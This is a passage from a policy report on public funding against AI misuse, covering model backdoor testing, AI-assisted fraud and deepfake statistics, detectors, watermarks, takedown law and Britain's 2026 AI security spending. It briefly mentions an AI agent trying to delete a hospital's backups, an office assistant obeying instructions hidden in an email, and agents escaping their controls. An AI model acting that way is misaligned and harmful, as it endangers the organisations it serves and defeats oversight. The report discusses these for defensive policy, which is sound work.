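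But reputation works well only when customers can see the failure. They notice an outage within minutes, but they may never learn of a backdoor. They also cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, so careful developers have trouble charging more for the extra work. Some of the damage would fall on people who never chose the model, such as a bank's customers if a poisoned coding assistant had left security holes in the bank's software. And when a stranger uploads an altered open-weight model, there may be no company with a reputation to lose.

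The objection is therefore strongest for routine security inside the large companies, such as limiting who can change the training data. These companies would probably pay for most of that anyway, and a government that buys their models can demand it in the contract. Public money is likely to add more where no company has both the means and the motive. For example, intelligence agencies know things about foreign spies that companies do not, and the open-weight models that thousands of organisations download need to be checked.

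A successor to TrojAI would also need much larger models, most of which AI companies own. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that these companies lend researchers to the programme and give it data and access to models. The companies would then be helping to test their own products, so an independent body would still have to plant the backdoors and keep secret which models contain them, as NIST and its partners did for TrojAI.

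## Fraud, voice cloning and sexual deepfakes

Predatory AI usually involves software that works as its makers intended, rather than a model that someone has tampered with. For example, a fraudster might clone a daughter's voice, or a teenager might make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph. The victims are mostly private individuals without security staff, and many learn of the attack only after the money has gone or the picture has spread, so remedies matter as much as defences.

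### What AI-assisted fraud costs

The FBI counted AI-assisted fraud separately for the first time in its figures for 2025. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses of $893 million in 22,364 complaints, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. That is about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in reported losses from all internet crime. The centre counted a complaint only if the person who filed it mentioned AI.

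The table compares the AI-related losses that PPC Land reported with the centre's totals for each type of fraud, which IC3 published in a brochure:

| Type of fraud | Losses where the complaint mentioned AI | All losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Fake business emails | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1% |
| Technical support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 1% |
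| Romance and false friendship | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| Employment | $13 million | $363 million | 4% |

The true figures are probably higher, because someone who trusted a fake video of a celebrity recommending shares may never learn that it was fake. But the count doesn't measure how much difference AI made. Some of these frauds would have worked without it, and some victims may have wrongly suspected AI.

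Cloned voices account for little of the total. In "distress scams", a caller imitates a relative in trouble and asks for money. Rescorla describes a mother who paid $15,000 after hearing what she thought was her daughter's voice. Such scams cost Americans just over $5 million in 2025, less than 1 per cent of the losses from AI-related investment fraud. People aged 60 and over filed 14 per cent of the complaints that mentioned AI but suffered 39 per cent of the losses.

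### Counting AI-made abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds images of child sexual abuse online and works to get them removed. It assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). That was 40 per cent more than in the whole of 2025, when the IWF assessed 4,512, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026).

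The longer trend is less steady, as the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025 before rising again. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) counted 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, including 3,443 videos, up from 13 videos the year before. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) reports that the combined total rose by only 14 per cent, which implies a 2024 total of about 7,000, nearly all still images. The figure of 6,310 seems to cover only still images, so it cannot be compared with the 8,029.

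These totals depend on what the charity finds and on whether its analysts can tell that an image is AI-made. They look for obvious mistakes in the picture. Sometimes they can tell only because they recognise a child from earlier abuse images and know the scene never happened. As the software improves, they will probably mistake more AI images for photographs.

The American figures are much larger and easier to misread. US companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports with some connection to AI. Amazon sent 1.1 million of them after finding suspected abuse images in data meant for training AI models. According to Bloomberg's reporting, as recounted by Stanford CIS, all 380,000 reports Amazon had sent by mid-year concerned known images of real victims.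 Amazon said none of the material was AI-generated. Most of the 1.5 million reports therefore came from a company cleaning its training data, which is a defence.

About 182,000 reports did involve people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images. In another 133,000, NCMEC could not tell how AI had been used. Companies also often fail to label the AI-generated files they send. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* says that between 2023 and 2025 its staff identified 158,000 files as AI-generated, while companies had marked only about 11,000.

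In Britain, children can ask a service called Report Remove to block explicit images of themselves. It received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). These figures don't measure how many children are affected. The children may have been wrong about some of the images, and others may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI. A survey of a random sample of schoolchildren would give a better estimate, and would also reach those who never report.

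### Why detectors fail outside the laboratory

A detector of forged media is usually a model trained on thousands of genuine and fake examples. It picks up traces that people miss, such as a faint repeating pattern in the pixels or lips that move slightly out of time with the speech. But these are the traces left by the programs that made its fake examples. A new program leaves different traces, and a messaging app may erase the ones the detector relies on when it compresses a video.

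Facebook ran a contest for deepfake detectors in 2019 and 2020, with $1 million in prizes. The highest accuracy was about 83 per cent on the public test videos, but 65 per cent on videos the contestants had never seen, where guessing would have scored about 50.

Later detectors did no better on material in circulation. Chandra and colleagues built a test, Deepfake-Eval-2024, from genuine and fake media shared in 2024 on 88 websites and in 52 languages. They used the same kind of score as TrojAI, where guessing gets 0.5. Compared with earlier tests, the scores of published detectors fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images, so a detector that had been nearly perfect in the laboratory was little better than guessing. Commercial detectors and those the team retrained on the new material did better, but none matched a human forensic analyst.

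Retraining a detector helps only until the next generation of software for making fakes. Rescorla expects forgers to stay ahead because they can run a fake through the detector and keep changing it until it passes. A private detector that limits how many files each user can check would make this harder, but fewer people could use it.

### DARPA's SemaFor programme

DARPA anticipated part of this problem. Its Semantic Forensics programme (SemaFor), which started work in 2020, looked for errors of meaning, which might remain detectable for longer than traces in the pixels. DARPA's example was a generated face with mismatched earrings. Another such error would be a news report that describes a winter protest but has a photograph of people in T-shirts.

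The programme set its teams three tasks. Detection meant deciding whether an item was fake, and attribution meant checking whether it came from the person or organisation presented as its source. Characterisation meant judging whether someone had made the fake for a malicious purpose, which would help an analyst with thousands of altered pictures to set aside the jokes and advertisements. As in TrojAI, some teams built the tools and others evaluated them.

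Before Nvidia released its image generator StyleGAN3 in 2021, it gave SemaFor's researchers sample images from it so that they could test their detectors. This gave defenders a head start, as maintainers get when an AI company shows them a new model early. But the arrangement depended on Nvidia's goodwill, and defenders get no such early access when a criminal alters an open-weight model in private.

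By DARPA's count, the programme had produced hundreds of analytical methods by 2024. DARPA published a catalogue of the open-source ones and opened a series of public challenges in detecting AI-generated images. It later agreed with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of a non-profit safety organisation, to continue the evaluations. This was sensible because detectors need regular testing for as long as people rely on them, and a research agency's programmes end. But the number of methods is weak evidence of how well they work on new fakes, which now rarely contain mistakes such as mismatched earrings.

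### Watermarks and signed records

A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator adds to everything it makes. In a simple version, the program secretly chooses 10,000 pairs of pixels, then makes one pixel in each pair brighter by one step and the other darker by one step. Nobody can see the change. To check a picture, the detector subtracts the second pixel of each pair from the first and adds up the results. In an ordinary picture the differences mostly cancel out. If they typically vary by about 40 steps, the total will usually be within a few thousand of zero, because its standard deviation is

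40 × √10,000 = 4,000.

The watermark adds 2 to each difference, or 20,000 in all. That is five standard deviations, which would happen by chance less than once in a million pictures.

Cropping the picture moves the pixels and defeats this simple version. Google's SynthID is harder to damage, but Rescorla reports that people have already found ways to remove it, and that there are theoretical reasons to doubt any watermark can be both publicly checkable and impossible to remove. Criminals can also use an open-weight model that adds no watermark. Watermarks are therefore most useful for identifying output from big commercial products whose users aren't trying to hide anything.

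Signed records, by contrast, authenticate genuine material. A coalition of technology and media companies developed the C2PA standard, which covers later edits as well as the camera's signature. If an editor crops a photograph, the editing program adds its own signature, so a reader can trace the picture back to the camera.

The mathematics is sound, but few people benefit from it yet. In July 2026 Rescorla found that iPhones did not add the records, only Google's latest phones did, and no web browser displayed them. Messaging apps and social networks often strip them out. Most genuine photographs have no record, so a missing one doesn't show that a photograph is fake. An attacker who extracts the key from one camera can also use it to sign fakes. Rescorla still thinks these records are the most practical defence against disinformation, and suggests that governments start by signing what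 they publish.

Neither method would have helped the mother who paid $15,000. Phone companies can authenticate the number a call comes from, but a caller who claims to have lost their phone has an excuse for using an unfamiliar number. For private individuals, hanging up and calling the relative's usual number may be a better defence than any detector. Researchers could test ways to get people to do this when they are frightened.

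### The Voice Cloning Challenge

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, announced a prize contest on cloned voices in November 2023. The FTC accepted written proposals for less than two weeks in January 2024. The judges considered whether each idea was practical, put the burden on companies instead of consumers, and would still work as the technology changed.

Three winners shared $35,000 that April:

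- **AI Detect** would use AI to tell real voices from synthetic ones.
- **DeFake** adds small distortions to a recording so that cloning software produces a poor copy.
- **OriginStory** is a microphone with sensors that check that a living person is speaking, and it marks the recording as human.

The commission also recognised the security company Pindrop for a cloned-voice detector, but gave it no money because it was a larger organisation.

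Each idea has an obvious weakness. AI Detect, like other detectors, has difficulty with new software, DeFake cannot protect recordings that are already public, and OriginStory would need phone makers to change their hardware. The contest could not show how serious these weaknesses were, because the judges scored descriptions of the entries rather than testing them on a common set of cloned voices. The total prize was less than an eight-hundredth of what DARPA paid in its AI Cyber Challenge. The commission got a cheap survey of ideas, and it had said beforehand that a lack of workable ones would be a warning to policymakers.

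### British tests of detectors

Britain has put more effort into testing. In 2024 the Home Office, the science department and the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for AI research, ran a Deepfake Detection Challenge. They gave companies and universities five problems and a shared collection of real and synthetic media to work with.

In February 2026 the government said it would work with Microsoft and others to develop a standard way to evaluate deepfake detectors. It planned to test the detectors on sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation, and use the results to tell industry what it expected. It had just held a four-day exercise in which more than 350 people, including police and intelligence staff, tried under pressure to tell real media from fake and partly altered media.

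A common test of deepfake detectors is a good use of public money, because a bank cannot easily check a vendor's claim of 98 per cent accuracy and the vendor has little reason to publish its failures. Vendors can train on any test material that is public, so the government would have to keep some of it secret and add new fakes every few months. It should also publish separate scores for compressed video, noisy phone calls and languages other than English.

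### Removing an image

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty.

Platforms find copies by matching images. A simple program shrinks a picture to a grid of 8 by 8 squares, then writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the others. The resulting 64 digits are called a perceptual hash. Saving the picture in another format might change two or three digits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. If the platform treats up to six differences as a match, it will find the saved copy and wrongly match very few unrelated pictures. But cropping shifts the grid and can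 change many digits. The legal duty covers only identical copies, so a victim may need to make a new request for each altered one.

Matching works well on old material, and more than half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were repeats. NCMEC also runs a free service, also named Take It Down, for people who appear in explicit images taken before they were 18. It converts the images into hashes, or digital fingerprints, and shares these with participating platforms. In 2025 people used it for more than 273,000 images and videos. But a hash cannot find a new AI-generated picture of the same child, because the new picture has a different hash.

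Few studies test whether removal works, but they can be very informative. Before the Act, Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude pictures of invented adults on X. They reported half as breaches of copyright and half as intimate images shared without consent. X removed all the images reported for copyright within about a day, but had removed none of the others after three weeks. The technology was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the law and how X responded to it.

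Researchers should repeat that experiment on several platforms now that the 48-hour duty applies. In 2025, companies took an average of 2.6 days, or about 62 hours, to remove material after a notice from NCMEC, but a few sites may have been much slower. Researchers should track each picture for months to see whether it reappears. They should also submit false requests, because the Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith and sets no penalty for people who misuse the process. They could also ask victims what help they needed and when, since an image that spreads through a school in an afternoon may do most of its harm before it is removed.

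### Repaying fraud victims

Since October 2024, British banks have had to repay most customers tricked by fraudsters into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, normally within five working days. Banks can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud, but customers have extra protection if a vulnerability left them open to the scam. In the regulator's early figures, banks returned nearly 90% of the money lost in eligible claims.

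Charging the receiving bank gives it a reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect money. Because both banks pay, a government grant for fraud detectors would probably add little. Phone companies and social networks do not share the cost under these rules, although many frauds start with them.

The rules do not cover payments abroad or transfers to an account the victim controls, so they exclude much investment fraud. Victims often send money to a cryptocurrency account in their own name and pass it on from there. Investment fraud made up 71 per cent of the AI-related losses that Americans reported.

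Repayment also doesn't recover the money from the criminal, but a bank can do so by stopping the transfer in time. In 2025 the FBI and the banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion in transfers they tried to stop, or 58 per cent, though these figures cover fraud of all kinds. The FBI also contacted 3,780 people who were being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment schemes, and 78 per cent of them had not known it.

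British banks may hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours, and they could run trials to see which delays and warnings persuade customers to cancel. Claims data could also show whether guaranteed repayment makes customers less careful, as some banks feared. Banks and police can't know how often fraudsters use cloned voices unless somebody asks the victims, so the claim form should include the question.

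### Banning nudification apps

The European Commission announced that the EU's ban on nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026. The ban, part of an amendment to the EU's AI Act, also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Unlike the American removal duty, it applies to the software before anyone has made an image.

Regulators will need tests that distinguish a banned product from an ordinary image editor that someone misused. Some products are easy to classify from their advertising. A general-purpose editor is harder, because it may block a plain request but accept a reworded one. Rescorla points out that software can recognise nudity fairly well but cannot determine from a picture whether the person consented, or whether they are 17 or 18. A company that wants to be safe may have to block all nudity.

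Testing whether an AI model can make sexual abuse images of children can be illegal, because the test may produce such images. Britain has moved to let approved bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) run these tests. Other governments would need to create a similar exemption before funding such research.

A ban might move abuse elsewhere rather than reduce it. The website Mr. Deepfakes closed in 2025 after press coverage and the passage of the Take It Down Act, but Rescorla cites research by Cuevas and Ribeiro indicating that users moved to other sites, so total activity did not fall. Researchers could now compare searches, downloads and victims' reports in EU countries with those elsewhere. This work would be fairly cheap, and it is urgent because it needs figures from before the ban.

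### Adoption and open-weight models

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says that "the science is comparatively mature" on child safety and image abuse. It lists the main obstacles as a lack of common standards, slow adoption and safeguards that users can easily remove.

There is good evidence that companies are slow to adopt existing tools. By the end of 2025, more than 2,000 companies had registered to send reports to NCMEC, but only 78 used its list of 12.1 million hashes. When X connected the image generator Grok to its network, users made explicit versions of other people's photographs on a large scale. X could have prevented most of this with existing software that detects nudity. Public money could pay for shared standards and help small platforms install existing tools, while the law makes large ones pay for their own.

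Open-weight models are the main reason to keep funding technical research. A user can adapt one on a home computer to produce likenesses of a particular child from a small set of photographs. The resulting file runs offline, so no company can refuse the request or see the image. In December 2025, Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) analysts found 202 such files on a single forum. British law now bans adapting or distributing models to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years, but police can enforce the ban only when they find the files.

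Bengio and colleagues accept much of this argument. They want ways to remove a model's capacity for nudification that still work after the model is retrained, and they consider careful filtering of the training data the hardest safeguard to undo at present. But the IWF explains that a model that has never seen an abuse image can still combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex. A developer could leave all sexual images out of the training data, though this would make the model somewhat less useful to legitimate users. Somebody could still add the missing knowledge later, and nobody yet knows how to reliably prevent that.

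The judgement about mature science also applies to images but not to fraud. A platform can compare a picture with millions of known ones, but a cloned voice on a phone call is new each time, and the bank may never hear it. Public money is therefore better spent on research into voices and live video than on another tool for matching known pictures.

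## Britain's programme, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 the British government promised £8.5 million for research to protect society from deepfakes, cyber-attacks and other risks of AI. In October 2026 it announced £415 million for AI security, with no separate item for deepfakes or fraud.

### The first grants

The £8.5 million was for "systemic AI safety", which means protecting the institutions and infrastructure that AI affects. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government in £8.5m Bid to Tackle AI Cyber-Threats*, Shahar Avin, of what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), would lead the work with the Alan Turing Institute and UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder of research.

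Applications opened that October. AISI planned to spend £4 million in the first phase, giving about 20 projects up to £200,000 each, according to the government's launch notice, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. Applicants had to be based in Britain but could have foreign partners. AISI would judge applications on the risks the research addressed and the problems it might solve.

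AISI also wanted research on topics beyond malicious AI, including AI systems that fail unexpectedly, for example in finance, and the risks of using AI in healthcare and energy. A hospital needs a backup procedure whether its software fails by accident or in an attack, so one grant can fund research on both. This overlap makes it hard to say how much of the money was for defence against attackers.

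A grant of £200,000 probably pays for one or two researchers for a year or two. That is enough to study how fraudsters choose their victims, but not to build a voice detector and test it on several phone networks. Small grants made sense in a new field, where nobody knew which ideas were good. Christopher Summerfield, AISI's research director, said the aim was to generate "a huge body of ideas".

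In November 2024 the government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research, with £8.22 million of public money. The partners include GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and its National Cyber Security Centre. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership*, five Oxford departments would support ten doctoral students, and another team would study AI supply chains, meaning the data, software and models that an organisation gets from others. A poisoned open-weight model is a supply-chain problem, so this laboratory is the closest British counterpart to IARPA's TrojAI.

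Doctoral students take three or four years to train, which is slow for an urgent threat, but they could later staff bodies such as AISI. The intelligence agencies can tell researchers about attacks that no university would see, although secrecy may limit what the researchers can publish. The government also hoped that its money would attract more from industry.

The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with £5 million and the same limit of £200,000 per project. It was open to researchers and non-profits worldwide. Its topics included preventing misuse, protecting critical systems and keeping humans in control of AI that acts on its own. According to *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, AISI would prioritise work that would not happen without its support.

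That is a test of additionality, but it is hard to apply because every applicant has a reason to say the work depends on the grant. AISI could check afterwards what happened to the applicants it narrowly rejected. If most of them found other money and did the research anyway, the fund added little.

### Research on loss of control

AISI's next fund, the Alignment Project, mainly addressed loss of control. Alignment means getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. AISI started the project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and offered grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with OpenAI among the new donors, and AISI had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

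Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), modelled partly on DARPA, funds a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which aims to develop ways to prove mathematically that an AI system's actions are safe. For example, if an AI system scheduled the power flowing through an electricity grid, engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a rule, such as a limit on the power each cable may carry. The AI system would have to supply a proof that its schedule obeys the rule, and a simple program would check the proof. If the check failed, the old control system would take over.

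A checker of this kind would reject a dangerous schedule whether the AI had made a mistake or someone had poisoned it, so the research could also help against attackers. However, the checker relies on an accurate model of the grid. A proof that no cable will overload does not guarantee that the real grid is safe if the engineers left a cable out of the model or a saboteur cuts one.

ARIA has room to do more, though its funding covers all its subjects, including robots for adult social care. The London Weekly reports that its budget is due to rise from £220 million to £400 million a year by 2030. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, put ARIA's settlement in the 2025 spending review at £1 billion or more.

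### What AISI does with its budget

AISI received £240 million in the same spending review, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. The money was part of a £2 billion plan for AI that runs from 2026-27 to 2029-30, according to Highways Magazine. If AISI's share covers the same four years, it averages £60 million a year, about seven times the whole systemic safety fund.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas: cyber-attacks, dangerous uses of science, crime, autonomous systems, societal resilience, and AI that manipulates people. AISI looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and that the most advanced AI makes much worse. It also considers whether a government research body is best placed to deal with them.

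Much of the work is testing models. To see whether models would help with crime, AISI wrote requests for help with offences such as embezzlement, reworded them in many ways and sent them to a range of models. Another model graded each reply as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. AISI acknowledges that the test covered only single requests in text, so it would miss a criminal who splits a request into innocent-looking steps or one who wants a cloned voice.

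A model can also answer a criminal's question without helping much, if the answer is easy to find online. AISI therefore wants to measure "uplift", the difference that a model makes. In its planned experiments, some people attempt a task with an AI model and others with only the internet. If 35% succeed with the model and 20% without it, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

AISI had built more than 80 automatic tests covering cyber-attacks by the time it wrote the agenda. It also asks specialists to work with a model to find out the most it can do, because a skilled attacker would do the same. AISI passes its findings to ministers and to the companies, which can then strengthen their safeguards.

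This mostly helps with prevention, and only for models that a company still controls. AISI also does some research on protecting the targets, such as how to give defenders access to powerful tools before attackers get them, and which organisations are most vulnerable to AI-assisted attacks. But its budget doesn't pay for a hospital to replace its old equipment.

### The weeks before the package

The prime minister gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in cabinet in 2026. On 12 October, Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the government took seriously the "extraordinary predictions" the public had recently heard from AI companies and their employees. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing had also increased the pressure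 on governments.

Narayan argued that laws achieve little unless the state has the expertise to enforce them. He compared AI with early factories, where the first laws to protect children did little good until the government created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. AISI is better staffed, with more than a hundred technical experts, but it relies on companies' cooperation to test their best models, whereas factory inspectors had a legal right to enter mills.

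The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilot projects had used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Ministers decided to extend the work. Stan reported that Narayan later gave the BBC a lower figure of 500 unknown flaws. Both figures could be right, since a "potential" vulnerability may turn out to be harmless or already known.

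The pilots are the best evidence for the cyber items in the package. They worked on real government systems and included repairs, which DARPA's contests mostly had to simulate. The totals would be more informative if the government also published how many of the flaws were serious and how long each took to fix.

Ministers also said they would consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. One idea is to have organisations report near misses. For example, if an AI agent at one hospital tried to delete the backup files and a separate check stopped it, a prompt report could lead other hospitals to add the same check. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were also working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

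News of the PHP flaws came eight days later, and the Treasury announced the package four days after that. The flaws made the cyber items easier to justify, but officials had probably planned most of them already. A government rarely designs and costs a new national centre in four days, and the pilots had begun well before.

### The package of October 2026

On 24 October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed four security items. The Budget on 28 October left those amounts unchanged and added two more, as Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported:

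| Item | Amount | Share on 24 October | Share after the Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | 40% | 34% |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | 29% | 25% |
| Centre to find vulnerabilities | £70 million | 17% | 15% |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | 14% | 13% |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | – | 8% |
| Cyber security in public services | £24 million | – | 5% |
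| **Total** | | **£415 million** | **£479 million** |

The rest of the package, which came to more than £700 million after the Budget, mostly supports British AI companies, chip design and research into AI's effect on jobs.

The National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre will use AI to search for flaws in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The National Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend computer networks. Its £60 million includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber security companies. Officials will also plan a "regulatory sandbox", which would let companies try new products under a regulator's supervision.

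Stan pointed out that the Treasury had not said when the agents would start work or how much they could do without human approval. Both matter because an agent that wrongly cuts off part of a hospital's network can do as much damage as an intruder. The challenge fund could adopt DARPA's 2016 scoring, which penalised such disruption.

The National Agentic Security Unit will monitor AI agents that operate outside their intended controls, and respond to incidents. That description fits loss of control, but it also fits some attacks, such as when an AI office assistant obeys instructions in a stranger's email. Responders may not know at first whether they are dealing with an attack or a loss of control, so it makes sense for one unit to handle both.

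#### Spending period and new money

It is unclear how fast Britain will spend the £415 million. The Treasury said the AI Economics Institute would get £23 million over three years, but gave no period for the four security items. If AISI spends its extra £120 million evenly over the three financial years from 2027-28 to 2029-30, its average annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million. If the money has to last six years, it will add only £20 million a year.

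The Treasury described AISI's £120 million as additional, and the biosecurity initiative and the vulnerability centre as new. A new centre can still use money that a department would otherwise have spent on similar work, and the government was already paying to search for flaws through the pilots. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) says that all the Budget's policies are "fully funded over the forecast", which runs to 2031-32. This means the government has accounted for their cost, but the money for any one of them could still have come from another programme.

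Funding has grown since 2024. The systemic safety grants, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the Challenge Fund totalled £21.7 million, about a nineteenth of the four items combined. But this comparison exaggerates the growth in research, because much of the new money will pay for running services such as a vulnerability centre.

#### What the package leaves out

None of the six items is specifically for fraud, voice cloning or sexual deepfakes, although these already harm many people. Some of AISI's money may go to them, since crime is one of its six areas and it has been exploring ways to combat AI-generated images of child abuse. Ministers have so far relied more on the law than on funding. Narayan was the minister responsible for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent, and banks already have to repay most victims of transfer fraud. The law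 is better suited to image abuse than to voice cloning, which still needs research.

The package also provides much more money for finding flaws than for helping organisations fix them. The £24 million for public services must cover hospitals, schools and local authorities. England alone has more than 20,000 state schools, which would get less than £1,200 each even if they received all of it. Old equipment is expensive to replace, and councils cannot use the new vulnerability centre's warnings without staff to act on them.

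Companies may eventually have to pay for more of this work. Koopman reported that ministers would consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches and how to deal with insecure technology at its source. Liability would give software makers a reason to fix old versions they now ignore, but many websites run on free software written by volunteers, who could not pay.

The priorities were a political decision. The Treasury gave reasons for each item but did not rank the threats or estimate how much harm each pound would prevent. The United States has a more formal procedure for biodefence, but it is slow and did not prevent an unfounded order for 75 million doses of anthrax vaccine. The British method was quicker but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether biosecurity deserved more than twice as much money as the vulnerability centre.

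One argument for this choice is that a pandemic can kill millions of people, and no bank or software company has much reason to pay for protection against one. Public money therefore probably adds more to pandemic defence than to cyber security, which has a large private market. The argument against it is that AI-assisted cyber-attacks and fraud are already happening, while an AI-assisted pandemic is still a prediction.

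### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The biosecurity money consists of £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million to improve surveillance and develop countermeasures for priority pathogens.

The £65 million (about $87 million) can pay for early research and perhaps some trials, but Britain is unlikely to get a new vaccine licensed on its own. American officials estimated in the 2000s that developing one vaccine cost $500 million or more. Britain would still need a larger buyer, like BARDA in the United States, or a company that expects to sell the product.

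According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab's first two tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. The lab covers a wide range of biological threats, including those that AI makes possible, so it is useful even if nobody ever uses AI to create a pathogen.

AI is well suited to early detection, which means finding a faint pattern in a lot of data. For example, a laboratory could read the genetic material in a city's sewage every week. Most of the fragments come from harmless bacteria, and many match nothing in the databases, so a single unfamiliar fragment means little. But if its share doubles each week, from 2 in every billion fragments to 4, 8 and then 16, something is probably spreading. A model could then estimate what kind of organism the fragment came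 from, and staff could test samples from patients.

Speeding up vaccines is harder, because AI can shorten only some of the steps. It can propose thousands of proteins for a vaccine in a day, but someone still has to make them, and trials in people take months or years. The lab will work with the British medicines regulator to prepare for emergencies and to inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines. If they settle early what evidence such a medicine needs, they could avoid the kind of confusion over requirements that delayed VaxGen's anthrax vaccine.

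The lab will be an independent, non-profit organisation, unlike AISI, which is part of a government department. The government wants it to move as fast as a private company and to attract people from industry, and an independent body can usually pay specialists more than the civil service does. Ministers intend some of its money to come from philanthropists. A committee of scientists from universities, industry and charities will advise it. Three public bodies responsible for human health, animal and plant health, and defence science will take part in the wider initiative.

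Independence also gives Parliament less direct control over the non-profit lab than it would have over a department. The lab's staff may handle dangerous information or models without the safeguards that apply to other users, so the lab will need vetting and security as strict as a government laboratory's. Even those measures may not be enough, because an insider at a government laboratory may have sent the anthrax letters in 2001.

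### Depending on AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million, twice what the government is providing, mostly in kind rather than in cash. OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits (which pay for use of its models) and access to its most capable relevant models through a scheme called Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, access to its models and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and hopes to provide access to its models, and Basecamp Research, a London company, will provide models designed for biology.

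A credit is usually worth less to the lab than the same amount in cash, because the lab cannot use it to hire a biologist or buy a sequencing machine. It also costs the company less than its face value, because the company charges more for its models than they cost to run. If running a model costs 40 per cent of the list price, £100 million of credits costs the company £40 million. The lab can use the full £200 million only if it has enough staff and suitable problems.

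A more serious worry is that these companies' products create part of the risk. The Cabinet Office itself says that more capable AI could make harmful biological work easier. If the lab's researchers found that a sponsor's new model gave dangerous help to someone trying to make a virus, they would have to report this about a company that provides much of their resources. Even if the company never complained, the researchers might choose to study other subjects.

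The companies could also stop providing access, or raise their prices when the credits run out. By then the lab might have built its detection system around one company's model. Both companies are American, so the US government could cut off access too.

British ministers share some of this concern. Narayan said in the announcement of the package that "we cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". In April DSIT (2026), the science and technology department, had already called for Britain to have more control over AI to protect its national security. Two days before the Budget, Koopman (2026) reported in *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants* that technology executives had warned that Britain risked becoming dangerously dependent on foreign companies. The risk exists even though such executives may benefit from a policy that favours British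 suppliers.

The reply is that the research needs the best models, which Britain does not make. The lab's £100 million is far too little to develop a rival. Ordinary customers may also be unable to do this work, because companies block many questions about dangerous pathogens. "Trusted access" lets approved researchers ask them. In *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) argued more generally that AI companies should work with the government in what he called a "generational endeavour". There is also a fairness argument for having the companies help pay for defences against risks that their products increase.

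How serious the worry is depends on what the lab does. OpenAI and Anthropic have a direct conflict of interest if it judges whether their models are safe to release, but no reason to want a particular answer if it looks for new viruses in sewage. AISI could make the safety judgements instead, since it already tests models and gets its core budget from the government. This would be easier if AISI took no money from the companies for such tests. The Alignment Project already accepts contributions from some of them, although for a different kind of research.

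The government could reduce the other risks by insisting on contracts that give the lab a right to publish and several years' notice of any change. The Cabinet Office has not said whether the lab may publish results that embarrass a sponsor, how long the credits last or what happens if a company withdraws. The lab already has more than one supplier, which helps if it builds tools that can switch between models.

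The lab could also occasionally check that its most important tools still work on an open-weight model. That model would be some months behind the best ones, but no company could cut off the lab's access to it.

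## Plans in the United States, the European Union, Canada and China

Britain depends on American companies for access to the best models. The United States government can attempt more than Britain's because it has legal powers over those companies and decades of experience funding security research.

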